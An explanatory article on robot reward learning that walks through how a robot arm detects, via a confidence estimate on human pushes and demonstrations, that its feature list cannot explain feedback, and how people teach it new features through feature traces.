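# How a robot learns new reward features when human feedback does not fit the ones it has

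## What does it mean for a robot's features to fail to explain human feedback?

Reward learning is the branch of robotics that tries to infer from people's behavior how they want a task done. The robot scores possible movements with a reward function, carries out the best-scoring one, and changes the function when a person demonstrates the task or steps in to correct it. Most such systems build the function from a short list of features, which are measurable aspects of the task that a designer chose beforehand, such as speed or height above the table. A person's feedback can change how much each feature counts, but this adjustment cannot teach the robot about anything the list leaves out.

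A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk. Its path runs over an open laptop, so the laptop's owner pushes the arm to one side. The robot has two features, the cup's height above the table and its tilt. The push gives information about what the owner wants, but no weighting of height and tilt can represent "keep the coffee away from the laptop". Researchers have used versions of this example as a test case since 2017, and *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) still opens with it.

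### Scoring a movement

A state, written s, describes the scene at one moment. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, used 27 numbers for the positions of the robot's joints and the objects around it, plus the orientation of the robot's hand. A trajectory, τ, is a sequence of states from the start of the movement to the end. A feature, φ, turns each state into a single number, and adding up that number over the whole trajectory gives the feature total, Φ(τ). Each feature has a weight, θ, which says how much it counts. For the cup, the reward is

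R(τ) = −(θ_height × Φ_height(τ) + θ_tilt × Φ_tilt(τ)), or in short R(τ) = −θ·Φ(τ).

The minus sign makes every feature a cost, so a positive weight on height means "stay low". This is a convention, and papers differ on it. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017), which started this line of work, wrote the weighted sum as a reward with a plus sign. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) wrote it as a cost. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* calls the sum a reward but keeps the minus sign in its learning rule, which is correct only if the features count as costs. Merker and colleagues still use the weighted sum, as does *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026).

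People supply evidence about the weights mainly through demonstrations and corrections. In a demonstration, the person shows the robot the whole task, often by guiding its limp arm from start to finish. In a correction, the person intervenes while the robot is working, as with the push in the laptop case. Roboticists long treated pushes as disturbances. Under the usual scheme, impedance control, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its old path once the person lets go. Bajcsy and colleagues argued that people push on purpose, because the robot is doing something wrong, so the push should change the reward function.

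Learning from either kind of input is a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function that would make the observed behaviour a good choice. Classical IRL does this with a fixed list of features and a set of demonstrations. Deep IRL instead trains a neural network to compute the reward from the raw state. The drawback is that a great many functions fit the same few demonstrations, as Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. A person who steers the cup around the laptop once might want to avoid the laptop, but might equally well prefer upright cups or curved paths. People have to provide a lot of varied data for the network to tell these preferences apart.

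### From a push to a new set of weights

Inference of this kind needs a model of how people choose. The standard one treats them as noisily rational: they tend to pick trajectories with high reward, but not reliably. Its formula comes from the Boltzmann distribution in physics:

P(τ | θ, β) = exp(β R(τ)) / ∫ exp(β R(τ′)) dτ′

The left side is the probability that a person whose preferences match the weights θ chooses trajectory τ. The numerator grows exponentially with the reward of that trajectory. The integral adds up the same quantity over every trajectory τ′ the person could have chosen, so the probabilities sum to one. The number β, which is zero or more, sets how closely choices follow reward. Suppose there are only two trajectories and one has a reward 1 higher than the other. At β = 0 the person picks at random. At β = 1 the person picks the better trajectory about 73% of the time,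 and at β = 5 about 99%. Many methods fix β at 1. Later work estimates it instead, and treats a low value as a sign that the robot's features do not account for what the person did.

A push lasts a moment and touches the arm at one point of its path, whereas the model deals in whole trajectories. Bajcsy and colleagues bridge the gap by spreading the push along the planned path:

τ_H = τ + μA⁻¹u

Here τ is the planned trajectory, τ_H is the corrected one, and u is the person's push, which is zero except at the moment it is applied. μ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix A links each point to its neighbours. The push therefore also moves the points around it, while the ends of the path stay fixed.

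The robot then assumes that the person prefers τ_H to τ, and looks for weights that agree without straying far from its current estimate, θ̂. After an approximation that removes the integral, this means maximising

−θ·(Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ)) − ‖θ − θ̂‖² / 2α

The first part is the reward of the corrected path minus the reward of the planned one. The second part charges for moving away from the old weights, and a larger α makes such moves cheaper. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

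θ̂′ = θ̂ − α(Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ))

So the weights move by the difference between the two sets of feature totals. If the push reduced a feature's total, the person must dislike that feature, and its weight as a cost goes up. The robot replans at once and finishes the same task with the new weights.

This works when the robot already has the right feature. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the 2017 paper and a 2018 sequel, reports a study in which ten people corrected a robot arm on three tasks, including steering a cup clear of a laptop. They spent significantly less time and effort pushing the robot that learned than one that returned to its original path. But the learning robot had a laptop feature from the start, and the 2017 paper explicitly takes the relevant features for each task as given.

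The 2018 sequel dealt with the smaller problem of people pushing clumsily. Someone who means to lower a cup may also tilt it, and with the update above, the robot would learn from both changes. In the sequel, the robot updates only the feature whose total changed most. In a simulation with a clumsy user who wanted the cup lower but kept pulling it towards their body, this cut the average number of time steps that needed correcting from 5.24 to 3.56. The method helps only if the feature the person had in mind is among the candidates.

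### What the robot learns from the wrong list

A numerical example shows what happens when it is not. The planned path has five points, 15 cm apart, with the middle one directly over the laptop. The cup travels upright at a constant height of 0.5 m. The weight on tilt is 1 and the weight on height is 0, so the planner rates all upright paths equally and breaks the tie by taking the shortest.

The owner pushes the arm sideways, moving the three middle points by 15, 30 and 15 cm. A heavy arm is hard to push perfectly level, so the points also sink by 5, 10 and 5 cm.

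| Feature total | Planned path | Corrected path | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height (m) | 2.5 | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| Tilt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With α = 2, the weight on height rises from 0 to 0 − 2 × (−0.2) = 0.4, so the robot has learned to stay low. Updating one feature at a time would give the same result, since only height changed.

The robot now replans. Suppose it must keep the cup at least 0.3 m up, which clears the laptop. A straight path over the laptop with its three middle points at that height has a height total of 1.9 and a cost of 0.4 × 1.9 = 0.76. A path around the laptop at the same heights has the same cost, so the planner again takes the shorter, straight path. The coffee still crosses the keyboard, 20 cm closer to it than before. The path the owner pushed the arm onto has a cost of 0.92, so the robot now ranks it below the path over the laptop. A more skilful push would not have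 helped either, because moving the arm exactly sideways would have changed neither total and the update would have been zero.

Accidental changes like the dip occur when real people correct a robot. In their 2018 experiments, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct one particular aspect of an arm's movement, then ran the inference as though the robot had no feature for that aspect. The corrections still changed the totals of the features it did have enough to cause significant unintended learning. Their opening example resembles the laptop case. A person pushes the arm away from her body, and the robot, which has no feature for distance from people, learns to move closer to the table. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) describes the laptop case and a variant in which the robot has a feature for distance to objects but never learned to apply it to this arrangement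 of them. In the variant, the robot also attributes the push to the wrong feature.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) defines the general problem. The person has a true cost function in mind, but the robot can represent only the cost functions that its weights can produce. The robot's hypothesis space is misspecified when the true function lies far outside that set. Tracking uncertainty does not solve this. A robot could hold a careful probability distribution over every mix of height and tilt, and all of that probability would still be on wrong answers, because the method assumes that one of its hypotheses is correct. In the example, the path over the laptop and the path around it have identical feature totals at equal heights. The choice model therefore gives them the same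 probability for any weights and any β, even though the owner cares only about whether the robot passes over the laptop.

Merker and colleagues study a milder fault than misspecification, in which the robot has the laptop feature but the demonstrations pass the laptop at many different distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was busy keeping the cup upright. More demonstrations in which the person focuses on the laptop resolve this ambiguity, but they would not if the robot's reward sum had no laptop feature.

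### Why not write a longer list?

The designer may not think of laptops, because they work before the robot reaches anyone's home and, as Bobu and colleagues point out in the 2020 paper, may not know how the people there want it to treat their belongings. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* mentions examples from outside the home, including factory workers who care about the rotation of a part when the robot hands it over and passengers who care how fast a car takes a bend. Even when the designer knows which feature is needed, someone has to write a function that computes it, and for anything complicated that means trial and error.

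Any finite list of features leaves out some of the infinitely many possible ones, and the 2022 paper notes that this loss does not depend on how the robot combines the features it has. For example, if a robot's only features are height and tilt, it must give the same score to any two states that match in both, whether it uses a weighted sum or a neural network.

A designer who adds features to avoid missing one makes every correction more ambiguous. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, observe that one push away from a laptop also changes the distance to the table edge, the length of the path and the posture of the arm. Each of these that is on the feature list is another possible explanation for the push.

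Language models have made it much easier to list candidate features. Merker and colleagues say that relevant features are now easy to extract from a description of the task, and a model asked about carrying coffee across a desk would probably suggest keeping away from electronics. That makes the laptop an easier test than it was in 2017. The problem remains, because a task description contains only what somebody thought to include. Both Merker and colleagues and *Asking Smarter Questions* assume that a set of candidate features is already available. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, say more broadly that people give feedback based on what matters to them, while the robot interprets it as if it were about the robot's own features.

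### What can the robot do with the push?

The robot can update anyway, as the basic rule does. This causes no problem at the moment of the push, but the person later has to undo a preference for low paths that they never expressed, using more pushes that the robot may also misread.

When a robot's features can't explain a push, it can discount the push or stop. In the 2018 paper, Bobu and colleagues scale the update by the probability that the correction concerned a feature the robot has, so a push it can't explain barely changes the weights. The 2020 paper adds that a robot sharing a task with someone might stop and ask for clarification, while one working alongside a person might ignore the input and carry on. Twelve people tried the discounting method on a real robot arm. When they corrected something outside the robot's list of features, its movements ended up significantly closer to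 the ideal path, as measured by feature totals, than under the basic rule. When the feature was on the list, the two methods did equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with discounting. Their ratings of whether the robot had done the task the way they wanted did not differ significantly between the methods, which is about what one would expect, since discounting keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it the missing feature. The 2020 paper notes that the method does not let the robot "magically learn the correct behavior", so a robot that carries coffee over a laptop will keep doing so however often its owner pushes it away.

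The robot can instead learn the feature it lacks. One push is too little to learn from, because a shove to the side fits "away from the laptop", "away from me" and "towards the window" equally well. The robot needs more data, so *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* has the person guide the arm through a few short movements that start above the laptop and end clear of it. Suppose the robot learns a feature that equals 1 directly over the laptop and falls steadily to 0 at a distance of 30 cm. It adds this feature with a weight of zero and returns to the original push. The laptop feature totals 2.0 on the planned path and about 0.6 on the corrected one. That change of −1.4 is much larger than the change of −0.2 in height, so the robot updates only the laptop weight, to 2.8. The penalty is now 5.6 for crossing the laptop and about 1.7 for the corrected path, so the robot goes around.

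This is the only one of the three responses that gives the owner what they wanted, but it also requires the most work from them. They have to stop what they are doing, understand what the robot is missing, and teach it well enough that the feature also works in parts of the workspace they never demonstrated. That effort is wasted if the robot didn't need a new feature and the owner had just given a clumsy push meant to correct for one it already had.

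## How can a robot tell that a feature is missing?

When someone pushes a cup away from a laptop and the robot has no laptop feature, the push is an inefficient way to change any of the features the robot does have. The push lowers the cup a little, but a person who wanted it lower would have pushed down. Detection methods use this mismatch to tell that a feature is missing, and they measure it with β, the number in the Boltzmann model that sets how closely people's choices follow reward.

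A robot that holds β at 1 can explain an input only by changing its weights. If it also estimates β, it can conclude that no weights make the input a sensible choice. When the feature list covers what the person cares about, some set of weights should make the input look close to the best one available, so a high β fits. If the list leaves that out, the input looks almost random under every set of weights, and only a low β fits. Bobu and colleagues took the idea from work on predicting pedestrians' movements, and in their 2020 paper they call the estimate situational confidence. It measures how well the person's input matches the robot's features, so it can be very low even when the person is careful.

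### Estimating β from a push

The person pushes the arm while it is moving, so the robot doesn't have time to estimate β and the weights jointly. In 2018, Bobu and colleagues therefore split the problem. They assume that the person first decides which feature totals the path should have, then gives the least effortful push that produces them. The robot can check the second part without knowing the weights.

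It takes the actual push u, works out the corrected path τ_H and adds up that path's feature totals. It then searches for the smallest push, u*, that would have produced the same totals:

minimise ‖u*‖² subject to Φ(τ + μA⁻¹u*) = Φ(τ_H)

Finally it compares the two efforts:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. The formula comes from the choice model. After an approximation that removes the integral, the log-probability of the push is −β(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β, plus a constant. The first term falls as β grows and the second rises, and β̂ is the value that maximizes their sum.

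Suppose the robot's only features are height and tilt, and a person's push has a squared effort of 25. If the person pressed almost straight down, the smallest push with the same effect on height might have a squared effort of 24, so β̂ = 7 / (2 × (25 − 24)) = 3.5. If the person pushed mostly sideways and the arm also dipped, a light downward press with a squared effort of 4 might have caused the same dip, so β̂ = 7 / (2 × (25 − 4)), or about 0.17. A perfectly level push also gives a low β̂. It changes neither feature's total, so the smallest equivalent push is no push at all, and β̂ = 7 / (2 × 25) = 0.14.

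The formula counts wasted effort in absolute terms, so light pushes can score well even when all their effort is wasted. A gentle sideways nudge with a squared effort of 1 is entirely wasted as far as height and tilt go, but it gets 7 / (2 × 1) = 3.5, the same as the strong, well-aimed press. A robot using this number alone would tend to treat light pushes as explained and learn from them even when it lacked the feature they were about.

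To find out what values real pushes produce, Bobu and colleagues used the recordings mentioned earlier, in which 12 people corrected a robot arm's height above the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup, one at a time. The researchers computed β̂ with different features on the robot's list, so the same push could count as explained in one run and unexplained in another. Explained pushes had significantly higher values (F(1,521) = 9.9, p = 0.0017). Values for unexplained pushes were close to zero, while those for explained pushes covered a wider range, which the researchers attributed to some people pushing more skilfully than others. However, this is a difference between averages, and a robot has to judge each push individually.

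The 2018 method avoids a hard cut-off. The researchers fitted one curve to the β̂ values of explained pushes and another to those of unexplained pushes, and from these the robot calculates how probable it is that a new push concerned a feature it knows. People often change several features by accident, so it does this separately for each feature. The weight update becomes

θ̂′ = θ̂ − αw(Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ))

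where w lies between 0 and 1 and grows with that probability. In the earlier laptop example, the basic rule raised the weight on height from 0 to 0.4 after a sideways push. With w = 0.1 it would rise to only 0.04.

The user study described earlier compared this rule with the basic one on four tasks. The robot carried the cup too high in two of them and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. It had the relevant feature in one task of each pair and lacked it in the other. Participants first watched the faulty path and the ideal path they were supposed to teach. The main measure was regret, the difference in feature totals between the robot's path and the ideal one. Discounting reduced regret only when the feature was missing (p = 0.001, against p = 0.9991 when it was present). In that case, the robot's weights also fluctuated less (p = 0.0025). The 2020 paper is an extended version of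 the 2018 one and reports the same results for pushes, so the two papers count as one test of the method.

### Estimating β from demonstrations

With demonstrations the robot can do the calculation afterwards, so Bobu and colleagues estimate the weights and β together in the 2020 paper. The robot assigns a probability b(θ, β) to every combination of weights and β, and revises it after each demonstration τ:

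b′(θ, β) ∝ P(τ | θ, β) × b(θ, β)

For any set of weights, raising β shifts probability towards the paths that score highest under those weights. The demonstrated path becomes more probable if it is one of them, but if it scores no better than an average path, every increase in β makes it less probable, and the best fit is β = 0. When that happens for all weights, the posterior probability concentrates at the lowest values of β and spreads almost evenly over the weights.

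Doubling the weights and halving β leaves the model unchanged, so the researchers compare only weight vectors of length one. They also replace the continuous ranges with a grid of 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and approximate the integral over all paths with 1,500 sample paths. The robot flags a missing feature if the most probable β is below a threshold, ε, for every weight vector on the grid.

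Twelve people tested this by guiding the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf down to a table and across a laptop. The robot's three features were efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Feature on the list? | Result from single demonstrations | Result from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | High β and the right weights in 10 of 12 cases | Right weights, with β around 1 |
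| Avoid their own body | No | Low β for all weights | Still more probability on the lowest β |
| Avoid their own body, from another starting position | No | High β for "avoid the laptop" in some cases, low β in others | Low β, with "avoid the laptop" slightly ahead |
| Stay close to the table | Yes | No clear answer in the example shown | Right weights, with a fairly high β |

The first two cases went as the researchers had hoped, although two people passed too close to the laptop. Their demonstrations lowered the joint estimate of β to about 1, compared with about 100 for one good demonstration alone.

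The third case is a missed detection. From the new starting position, some people moved the cup around their own body along a path that also kept it well away from the laptop. The robot had a feature that fitted these movements, so it confidently learned the wrong preference. Other people ignored the laptop and took the shortest path around their body, and their demonstrations correctly produced a low β.

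The table case is closer to a false alarm. The feature adds up the distance from the table at every point, so the ideal path drops to the table at once and then stays close to it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is smoother and more natural. Bobu and colleagues treat the difference as noise in the demonstrations. One could just as well blame the feature, since most participants shared an idea of "close to the table" that the designers' formula did not capture. On that reading, the doubt indicated by β was justified, and pooling the 12 demonstrations hid a disagreement about what the feature should measure.

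### Acting on a low β

The 2018 and 2020 methods can skip an update or stop the task. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, the 2022 paper on Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), Bobu and colleagues use the same estimate to decide when the robot should ask for a new feature. The robot updates its weights as usual if β̂ is at or above ε, and otherwise asks the person to teach it a feature. Errors matter more here because an unnecessary request makes someone stop and teach a feature the robot does not need, whereas wrongly discounting a push only makes the robot learn too slowly from it. The 2022 experiments measure the quality of the learned features and rewards, so the evidence that β̂ separates the two kinds of push still comes from the earlier recordings.

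*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to robots that people steer by remote control. In shared autonomy, the robot infers what the operator is trying to do and blends its own movements with theirs. It has a list of possible intents, such as reaching a particular object, each with its own cost function C. If the operator wants something not on the list, the robot helps with the wrong task and the operator has to counteract its movements.

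The robot estimates one β for each intent:

β̂ = tk / (2(λ + C(path so far) + C(best way to finish) − C(best whole path)))

The three costs together measure how much worse the operator's path is than the ideal path for that intent. The formula divides this excess by t, the number of time steps so far, because even a good operator's small errors add up. The constant λ comes from a prior on β, and k is again the number of dimensions of the movement. The operator's share of control is the smaller of 1 and 1/β̂, where β̂ is the value for the most likely intent. At β̂ = 4, for instance, the robot contributes three quarters of the movement, and at 1 or below it contributes nothing.

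Zurek and colleagues show that helping in proportion to the probability of the most likely intent fails when the person's goal is missing from the robot's list. They simulated an arm moving along an ideal path to such a goal. One of the known goals fitted the movement badly but much better than the others did. Because the probabilities of the known goals have to sum to 1, that goal's probability quickly rose to 1, and a robot following this rule would have taken full control. But the β̂ for every known goal stayed low enough to leave the operator in charge.

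Eleven people then steered a simulated arm by keyboard, because the pandemic ruled out using a real one. They had to reach a known goal, reach an unknown goal and pour from a cup at an unknown place. They worked with the confidence-based method, with an older method that takes over as the arm nears the most likely goal, and without assistance. Compared with the older method, the confidence-based method let participants press fewer keys (p = 0.0005) and keep closer to the intended path (p = 0.005) on the two unknown tasks. They did about as well there as with no assistance, probably because the robot mostly left them alone. On the known goal, the confidence-based method was no worse than the older one.

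Participants next gave five demonstrations of each unknown task, and the robot used them to learn a new cost function by deep IRL. With this cost function added to its list, the robot helped participants pour with fewer key presses (p < 0.0001) and more efficient movement (p = 0.0054) than they managed without assistance. For the unknown goal, a simple task, only the number of key presses improved. In the survey, participants rated the robot well on the unknown tasks only after it had learned them.

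Here the robot learned a new cost function for a whole task, pouring at one spot. That did not give it a feature such as distance from a laptop, which it could weigh against height in other tasks. The demonstrations also came at a fixed point in the user study, so the study did not test whether the threshold would have triggered requests for them at the right moments.

### When the estimate goes wrong

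A low β can have causes other than a missing feature. The person may be clumsy, or may choose movements in a way that the Boltzmann model describes badly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person. Zurek and colleagues warned that a very erratic operator attempting a known task could seem to be attempting a new one, although their estimates tolerated some poor steering.

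The example demonstrations in the 2020 paper give a partial answer. A real person's imperfect attempt to keep the cup near the table still gave a moderately high β, while a flawless simulated demonstration of a missing feature gave the lowest values. So ordinary imprecision need not look like a missing feature. Repeated pushes should also help, since clumsy pushes should vary in direction while pushes about a missing feature should keep pointing the same way. The formula for pushes doesn't use this pattern because it scores each push separately.

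The robot can also make the opposite error, explaining the input with a feature it already knows when the right one is missing. This error is harder to catch, and Bobu and colleagues consider it perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. Their remedy is more varied input, because a wrong explanation that fits one demonstration is less likely to fit many. This partly worked in the third case in the table, where pooling the demonstrations brought β back down. But varied input is a lot to ask of someone who has pushed the robot once and expects it to respond.

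Longer feature lists make such misses more likely, so a designer who adds features as a precaution also makes it harder for the robot to detect those still missing. If the robot computes a single β̂ for its whole list, every added feature is one more total that the smallest push has to match. That push can only get larger, so the gap to the actual push shrinks and β̂ rises, even if the new feature is unrelated to what the person wants. Estimating β̂ separately for each feature doesn't remove the problem, because a longer list offers more chances of an accidental match. Bobu and colleagues note more generally that a very flexible set of reward functions may always contain one that fits.

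The threshold ε needs tuning too, because β has no natural scale. For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues suggested setting ε with a few simulated paths. For pushes, they used their recordings of people whose intentions they knew. Their update rule also contains a number that describes how much feature totals vary when a push is unexplained. If this number is far too high or far too low, the robot treats every push as explained. They had no automatic way to choose these settings. Someone installing a robot in a home would need examples of unexplained pushes beforehand, and those examples might not resemble pushes about a feature nobody had thought of.

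### When the robot has the feature but the demonstrations neglect it

The milder fault mentioned earlier, in which the robot has a laptop feature but the demonstrations neglect it, calls for a different test. Merker and colleagues developed Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ) in 2026 to detect this and ask about it. They replace the single β with one for each feature:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢΦᵢ(τ))

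In this version the weighted features count as rewards, and βᵢ describes how consistently the person attended to feature i. The formula contains only the product βᵢθᵢ, so if βᵢ is close to zero, the demonstrations are equally probable whatever the weight θᵢ is, and they give no information about it.

ASQ infers which features were neglected from the variance of the feature totals across demonstrations. Someone who takes care to avoid the laptop should pass it at more consistent distances than someone who isn't thinking about it. What counts as a large variance differs between features, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to every possible subset of the features. This gives two reference curves for each feature, one for when demonstrators attend to it and one for when they neglect it. The robot compares the observed variances with these curves and picks the most probable set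 of neglected features.

The number of possible sets doubles with each added feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight. People's demonstrations also vary in features that don't matter to them, and asking about those would waste their time. Merker and colleagues therefore first have a language model, GPT-5.2, remove features that a typical person would consider unnecessary for the task.

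The robot then says what it is unsure about, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from these, it assumes a high βᵢ for the feature it named and a low βᵢ for the others. For the original demonstrations, it assumes the reverse.

In simulation, a JACO arm carried coffee across a cluttered table. The features were distance from the laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and the tilt of the cup. Each simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more in response to the robot's questions. ASQ beat questions about randomly chosen features in all four cases with one neglected feature. Neglecting height did little harm initially, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to be low. ASQ kept its advantage when two features were neglected,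 but the size of the advantage depended on the pair. It also matched or beat random questions after the researchers added four irrelevant objects (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker). These tests favour ASQ somewhat, because the simulated people follow the same choice model that the researchers used to build the reference curves.

Twelve people who knew the four objectives then taught a real Franka arm to carry a mug. The robot asked for demonstrations in three ways: with no guidance, after showing the path it would currently take, or after naming the feature it was uncertain about. It always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether the robot could detect it. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test paths. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature,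 but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its path. Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001).

Much of this small gain came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When it weighted all features in them equally, naming the feature also lowered the score, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only when the robot has named a feature, because otherwise it has no information about what people were asked to focus on. That seems fair, but because the gain came largely from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations, the study gives weaker evidence that the demonstrations themselves were better.

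When the question named a feature, people mostly reported focusing on it, whereas those who had watched the robot's path often misjudged which feature was the problem. But people who were asked the question were also less consistent on the other features. In the task about distance from a person, the spread in laptop distance between participants was about three times as large as in the other two conditions. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce reported workload. Five people preferred it, five preferred seeing the robot's path and two preferred no guidance.

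The wording also caused trouble because participants interpreted it differently. Some took the robot's uncertainty about distance to the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved the arm closer than they had in the other conditions. Others kept the arm as far away as they could. Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour. They also propose that the robot ask whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations.

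ASQ can't find a feature that isn't on the list. For example, the robot needs a function for laptop distance before it can calculate how much that distance varies. A low β̂ after a push can indicate that a feature is missing, but the robot can't ask about that feature because it has no name for it. The person has to work out what is missing and find a way to show it to the robot.

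## How does a person teach the robot a missing feature?

In Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), the person teaches a missing feature by moving the robot's arm along a few short paths. Each path, called a feature trace, starts where the feature is strong and ends where it is weak. To teach the laptop feature, the owner starts with the cup over the keyboard and moves it away until they are happy with the distance. The robot trains a small neural network on these traces and adds it to its list of features. It then goes back to the push it couldn't explain.

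The method has changed little since its first version in 2021. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu, 2023) repeats the 2022 procedure unchanged, and Ngui and colleagues still build on it in their October 2026 work.

The whole sequence runs as follows:

1. The person pushes the arm, and the robot records the arm's deviation from its planned path 100 times a second.
2. The robot uses the first of these deviations to estimate β̂, its confidence that its features explain the push. If β̂ reaches the threshold, the robot skips to step 5.
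3. If β̂ is too low, the robot stops, asks for feature traces and trains a network on them.
4. It adds the network to its features with a weight of zero, and the arm goes back to where it was before the teaching.
5. It updates its weights from the recorded push.
6. It plans a new path with the new weights and carries on with the task.

In their 2022 experiments, Bobu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 without much tuning.

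### Why people move the arm instead of giving scores

Bobu and colleagues rejected the most direct way to teach a feature, which is to ask the person for its value, because a network would need a very large number of ratings and people are unreliable at putting precise numbers on their preferences. With this method, the robot could hold the cup in hundreds of positions while the owner rated each one from 0 to 1 for how far it counts as "over the laptop". The owner might rate a position 0.6 and then 0.4 ten minutes later, but can easily tell that a cup 20 cm from the laptop is less "over" it than a cup 10 cm away.

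A feature trace collects many such comparisons in a single movement. It is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ along which the feature never rises:

φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(sⱼ) whenever i < j

By default, every trace should also start at the feature's highest value anywhere in the workspace and end at its lowest. People can guide a small arm by hand and use remote control or a simulator for larger robots.

| Feature | Where a trace starts | Where it ends |
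|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | The hand is high up | The hand is at the table |
| Tilt of the cup | The cup is upside down | The cup is upright |
| Closeness to the laptop | The hand is over the middle of the laptop | The hand is as far away as the person wants |
| Closeness to a person | The hand is right in front of the person | The hand is outside an oval zone that reaches further in front of the person than to the sides |

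The traces have to differ, since ten copies of one trace teach the robot no more than one does. For the laptop, the owner should start from several heights and move away from it in several directions. If the feature has to work wherever the laptop is, the owner also needs to give traces with the laptop in different places.

### Learning from the order of the states

The network takes in a state and returns one number, the value of the feature. It has two layers of 64 units, and its parameters start out random. Training adjusts them until the outputs agree with the order of the states in the traces.

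This requires a formula for how strongly the network's current outputs support a given order. FERL uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning two scores into a probability:

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

The left side is the probability that state s has more of the feature than state s′. The formula has the same form as the Boltzmann model of human choice with two options and β fixed at 1. Suppose the network gives 0.9 to a cup over the keyboard and 0.2 to a cup near the edge of the desk. The probability that the first state has more of the feature is then 1 / (1 + exp(−0.7)), or about 0.67. If the two values are equal, the probability is 0.5.

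The ordering loss adds up a penalty for every pair in which s came before s′ on the same trace:

L_ord = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′)

With the values above, the penalty is 0.40. If the network had swapped them, the probability would be 0.33 and the penalty would be 1.10. Training reduces the total penalty by gradient descent, which raises the values of earlier states and lowers those of later states.

The method pairs each state on a trace with every later one, so a trace of 31 states, the average length in the 2022 experiments, gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 4,650. The method is also fairly tolerant of small mistakes in a trace, because if two neighbouring states are swapped, only one of the 465 pairs is wrong.

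The robot has learned less about the workspace than one might expect from 4,650 comparisons, because they all come from 310 states on ten lines. Recording states twice as often would roughly quadruple the number of comparisons but add almost no information about the places between the lines.

### Why order alone is not enough

The ordering loss depends only on differences in value between states in the same trace, so it doesn't determine how values in one trace compare with those in another. Suppose the owner gives two traces that both start over the laptop and move away, one just above the keyboard and the other half a metre higher. The network might learn values that fall from 1 to 0 along the low trace and from 5 to 4 along the high one. The loss would be the same as if both fell from 1 to 0, but the resulting feature would mostly measure height. A cup held high and well clear of the laptop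 would get a 4, higher than the 1 for a cup just above the keyboard.

FERL therefore has a second loss, which makes all the starts alike and all the ends alike. It pairs the start of each trace with the start of every other trace, and does the same for the ends:

L_equiv = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

Each term is smallest, at about 1.39, when the two probabilities are both 0.5, which happens when the network gives the two states the same value. In the example, the two starts have values of 5 and 1, and the two ends have values of 4 and 0, so each pair has a penalty of about 4.04. Bobu and colleagues also tried penalizing the distance between the two values directly, but this worked less well.

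Since all traces end at the same low value, where the person stops matters. In the laptop case, it sets the distance at which the robot is far enough from the laptop. For closeness to a person, the traces that run forward are longer than those that run sideways, and the network learns the oval shape because all their ends get the same value.

Ten traces give 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends, so there are 90 equivalence pairs against 4,650 ordered ones. With so few, training could settle on a function whose starts still differ. The full loss is therefore

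L = L_ord + λL_equiv

with λ set to 10, and Bobu and colleagues also added each equivalence pair to the data five times. For ten traces this gives the equivalence pairs a total weight of 90 × 5 × 10 = 4,500, close to that of the ordered pairs.

With fewer traces, equivalence pairs carry less weight relative to ordered pairs, because their number grows with the square of the number of traces. Two traces of 31 states give 930 ordered pairs but only two equivalence pairs, with a total weight of 100. A single trace gives no equivalence pairs, so the network learns only from the order of the states.

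### The range of the feature

Bobu and colleagues defined a feature as a number between 0 and 1 in their 2021 version of FERL, but in the 2022 version they allowed any non-negative value and normalized the result. The programs are more alike than these definitions, because in both the network can't output a negative number, and training rescales its output after every pass through the data, using the highest and lowest values so far.

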